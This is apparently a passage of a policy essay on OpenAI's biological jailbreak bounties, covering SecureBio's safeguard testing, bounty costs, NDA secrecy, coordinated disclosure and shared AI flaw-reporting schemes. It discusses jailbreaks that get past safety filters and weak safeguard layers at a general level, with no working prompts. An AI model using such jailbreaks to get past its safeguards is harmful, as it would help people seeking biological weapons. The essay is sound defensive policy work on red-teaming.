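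SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout because the filters blocked the requests. A bounty entrant using the finished product would have seen only refusals, with no reason to suspect that one layer of the safeguards was barely working. SecureBio argues that this layer matters because a jailbreak might get past the filters and OpenAI may turn the filters off for trusted users.

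### Finding flaws and certifying safety

The best defense of the bounties is that OpenAI can benefit from them even if they don't prove its models are safe. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist and aims only to make them hard to find, so a bounty is worth running if it turns up even one that other testers missed. Bounties are also cheap compared with automated testing. If a GPU-hour costs $1, the automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost at least $700,000, fourteen times the current prize.

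This defense fits the GPT-5.6 system card better than the GPT-5.5 one, in which OpenAI set out to test whether a universal jailbreak exists. A bounty can settle that question only if someone finds one, because no number of failed entries can rule it out. OpenAI's other stated aim, to fix any jailbreak quickly, is more realistic.

A bounty could also help show how hard jailbreaks are to find, if the organizer recorded how long people of known skill worked before one of them succeeded. Anthropic's demo gives a rough figure of one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work, though people who never came close presumably spent much of that time. Anthropic notes that the attackers' job was easier than it would be in reality, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and the company did not repair its filters during the week. Repeating the measurement on each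 new model under the same conditions would show whether jailbreaks were getting harder to find.

The prize could be a rough measure of how hard the safeguards are to break. If a capable person could reliably find a universal jailbreak in a day, $50,000 should tempt someone to do it, so a prize that stayed unclaimed for a year would suggest that finding one is harder than that. But this works only if capable people know about the prize, can get into the program and accept its terms, and if outsiders know whether anyone has won.

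## Secrecy and the case for common disclosure rules

OpenAI makes all entrants sign an NDA, and they are the people outside the company most likely to know whether anyone has won a bio bounty. In the April 2026 Hacker News thread, where most commenters were anonymous, some said the NDA alone would stop them from applying.

### What entrants give up

An entrant who doesn't win can't turn the work into a paper or a talk. One commenter compared this to an unpaid internship taken for the experience, except that the intern can't tell later employers about it.

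The NDA might also restrict work that an entrant did before joining. OpenAI's terms for the first three rounds put all prompts and findings under the agreement. A researcher who entered using a jailbreaking technique they had already developed might struggle to show that it was not a bounty finding. This ambiguity matters most for people who study jailbreaks for a living.

Another commenter worried that the NDA would still apply if OpenAI rejected an entry, which would let the company refuse to pay and keep the entrant from discussing it. The commenter was inferring this, since the full contract isn't public, but OpenAI listed no exception in its April terms for people who earn nothing.

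Under the NDA, entrants also can't publicly dispute OpenAI's account of a round. Suppose an entrant gets answers to all five questions, but OpenAI judges one answer too vague and pays nothing. If OpenAI then announced that nobody had won, the entrant couldn't tell anyone how close they came. OpenAI has made no such announcement so far.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, raised similar objections when OpenAI opened its general bug bounty in 2023, calling its nondisclosure rule "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She argued that the best researchers won't sign an NDA for uncertain pay, and that the public should hear about flaws OpenAI decides not to fix. The rule may have been less strict than a permanent ban. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that researchers had to stay silent until OpenAI's security team authorized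 release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of a report. OpenAI has announced no such target for the bio bounties.

### A disclosure outside the bounty

In 2025 an independent researcher came to believe that an OpenAI service was leaking other users' chat responses. The researcher reported this to OpenAI in late May but avoided the general bug bounty, believing that its NDA would apply permanently, even after a fix. The researcher received only an automatic reply and, after 45 days, published a warning without the technical details.

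Readers disagreed about the NDA. One called such terms standard for bounties and said anyone who dislikes them can publish independently, as this researcher had. Another replied that Mozilla, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple require only coordinated disclosure. One of two OpenAI security team members who joined the discussion thought the researcher meant the standard terms of Bugcrowd, which hosts the bounty. Both said OpenAI was happy for researchers to publish after a fix. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and likewise lists OpenAI's Bugcrowd program among the nine that allow public disclosure.

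The suspected leak was a false alarm. When an audio recording exceeded a processing limit, the system discarded it and sent the model an empty request. The model then made up a reply that looked like part of someone else's conversation. The researcher added OpenAI's explanation to the post.

The researcher got a detailed answer only after going public, but doing so also warned users about a leak that hadn't happened. A prompt private reply could have answered the researcher and avoided the false warning. The staff members' assurances don't help bio bounty entrants much, because the assurances concerned a different program and described OpenAI's usual practice, which a researcher can't enforce.

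### What has to stay secret

The case for secrecy is stronger for biological jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Anyone could use a published prompt immediately, without the skill needed to find it. Answers already obtained from the model could still help an attacker after OpenAI had blocked the prompt. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that flaws often transfer between similar AI systems. A prompt that no longer works on ChatGPT might therefore work on a competitor's model.

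A fix may also be incomplete. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its general bounty in 2023 because, it said, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted by TechTarget). A new filter might catch the winning prompt but miss a reworded version. Publishing even the general technique would then help people find a version that works.

These arguments cover the method and the answers. They don't justify silence about how many people took part or how quickly OpenAI repaired what they found. OpenAI could divide up the information from each round roughly like this:

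| Information | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working prompts, secret questions, the model's answers | Never | They could directly help an attacker |
| General type of technique | After a fix and checks on other companies' models, if at all | It may suggest variants |
| Number of entrants and hours worked | At the end of the round | They reveal nothing about the method |
| Number of universal jailbreaks and partial wins | After fixes | A count of open flaws would encourage attackers to look for them |
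| Severity on a fixed scale | After a fix | It shows how much help the jailbreak unlocked, but not how |
| Days from report to fix | After a fix | It shows how long the model was exposed |
| Retest results | After the retest | They show whether the repair also stops variants |

OpenAI would need to set the severity scale before the round began, or outsiders might suspect it of downgrading embarrassing results. In a round with few entrants, exact hours might identify someone, so OpenAI could give ranges.

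The summary could be a few sentences long. For example, OpenAI might report that 40 entrants worked about 900 hours and found two universal jailbreaks, that it blocked both within six days, and that the same entrants then spent 50 hours trying variants without success. An attacker would learn very little from this.

Anthropic published participant numbers, estimated hours and successes for its own contests. OpenAI could do the same without changing the NDA, which appears from its public terms to restrict only the entrants.

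### How software companies handle disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately and stays silent while the company confirms and repairs it. The two sides then publish an account of the flaw, usually crediting the researcher. If the company stalls, the researcher can publish after a deadline, such as the 45 days in the 2025 case, and this gives the company a reason to act.

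OpenAI follows much of this for ordinary software. In its policy on security flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep flaws confidential while it fixes them, and promises to agree on a disclosure timeline afterwards and to credit them if they wish. The policy excludes jailbreaks. In its terms for security research, Anthropic also asks for silence at first but affirms "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

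OpenAI allows itself more freedom to disclose flaws it finds in other people's software than it gives bounty entrants. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually waits for the owner's consent, but it may publish without consent if the owner seems unlikely to act or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest. The published bio bounty terms give entrants no comparable right.

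Some of the difference from software disclosure is reasonable. A public notice about a software flaw often tells customers to install an update, but only OpenAI can repair a model that runs on its own computers, so ChatGPT users gain less protection from learning the details of a jailbreak. A bio bounty entrant who threatened to post a working prompt after 45 days would also be threatening the public as well as OpenAI.

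Entrants would need some other way to put pressure on a company that ignored them. One option is a right to take an unresolved report to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's outbound policy similarly allows the company to pass a flaw to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the software owner's consent.

### Proposals for shared rules

Researchers and companies have proposed common rules for reporting AI flaws, and some are already in use. These rules cover AI flaws in general, and none sets terms for OpenAI's bio bounties.

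Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Drawing on their own work and informal talks with colleagues, they described researchers who feared that a developer would ban their accounts or sue them, and who sometimes shared findings only with close contacts. They asked for a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith under stated rules, and a technical safe harbor, which protects against account suspension.

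A technical safe harbor could give criminals an excuse for suspicious prompts. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Outside vetting would also reduce favoritism. The paper reports a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's research programs. This is weak evidence, but OpenAI could address the same suspicion about the bio bounty by letting another organization approve some entrants.

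A year later, a group of 34 authors published a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel summarize. Under this plan, a report would go through three stages:

1. The researcher fills in a standard form with the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the form should also give how often they appear, since a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next.
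2. The developer accepts the report through a channel that allows anonymity. It promises not to take legal action against researchers who followed its rules, and it may pay a bounty.
3. A new Disclosure Coordination Center sends the report to other affected companies and agencies. It sets a period of secrecy, handles requests to extend it, and eventually informs the public.

The third stage matters because companies fix jailbreaks at different speeds. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three companies, which need 10, 25 and 60 days to block it once they know about it. If the finder tells only the fastest company and publishes after its fix on day 10, the slowest company's model is exposed to a public jailbreak for the next 60 days. If a center tells all three at the start, it can delay publication until day 60, when every model has a fix.

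Longpre and Appel distinguish researchers who work under contract to a developer from independent ones. Bio bounty entrants need OpenAI's approval and sign its NDA, so they are closer to contractors. The plan would do more for someone who finds a biological jailbreak without joining the bounty. That person currently has few ways to get paid, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI does consider some flaws outside that program's listed categories case by case.

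The FLARE-AI website is an attempt to build part of the plan. It produces a standard report from as few as six answers and lets the user choose who receives it. Carnegie Mellon University compares it to the platform that its CERT Coordination Center runs for software flaws. The site was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it in July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

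Companies have made more progress on safe harbor. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard commitment for its customers. Those that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. The commitment applies to attempts to bypass safety measures, but HackerOne notes that adopting it does not change which products a program covers.

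HackerOne's commitment protects testing, but its description includes no right to publish. OpenAI runs its general bounty on the rival platform Bugcrowd, which has praised the idea of a coordination center.

US law leaves a gap in legal protection for AI researchers that company promises can't fully close. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, had earlier urged US policymakers to give AI safety research the kind of protection that security research has.

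The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has a channel that its members could use to share bio bounty findings. The members are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, including jailbreaks, and about dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. In a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members have confidentially exchanged collections of jailbreaks. OpenAI could therefore warn its main competitors about a winning prompt without publishing it, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

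The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet some of their duties under the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. Signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, according to a Future of Life Institute summary (2025). The reports must include the harm caused and the people affected, so a jailbreak that an entrant found and OpenAI blocked before anyone misused it would probably not count, though an attack using the same jailbreak might.

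### Cost, liability and dangerous reports

Shared reporting would cost money because a coordination center would need staff who could reproduce jailbreaks and judge biological risks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Broad duties could also produce too many reports. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that overly broad definitions of an incident could cause serious cases to be overlooked. The Forum's members would have to file many of those reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the warning is plausible. Cost is a poor reason for OpenAI to stay silent about the bio bounties, since it presumably already tracks its entrants, submissions and payments.

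Liability is a harder problem. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear lawsuits or penalties, or if sharing a flaw automatically requires them to report it to a regulator. Lawmakers could encourage sharing by making shared reports inadmissible in court. But if someone later used a reported jailbreak in an attack, that protection could stop the victims from proving that the developer had known about it.

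Reports of biological jailbreaks are also dangerous in themselves. A central database of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store what users enter by default. Sending one report to many organizations still creates many copies, and any of them could leak. One of the form's opening questions screens for child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. In those cases, the site directs the user to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. None of the opening questions covers biological hazards.

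A report of a biological jailbreak could instead go out in two steps. The finder would first send each developer a notice giving only the name of the affected model, the severity and a contact address. A developer that wanted to test its own model would then arrange a secure way to receive the prompt. The developer could run the prompt on its own test questions, so the finder would not have to send anyone else the dangerous answers.
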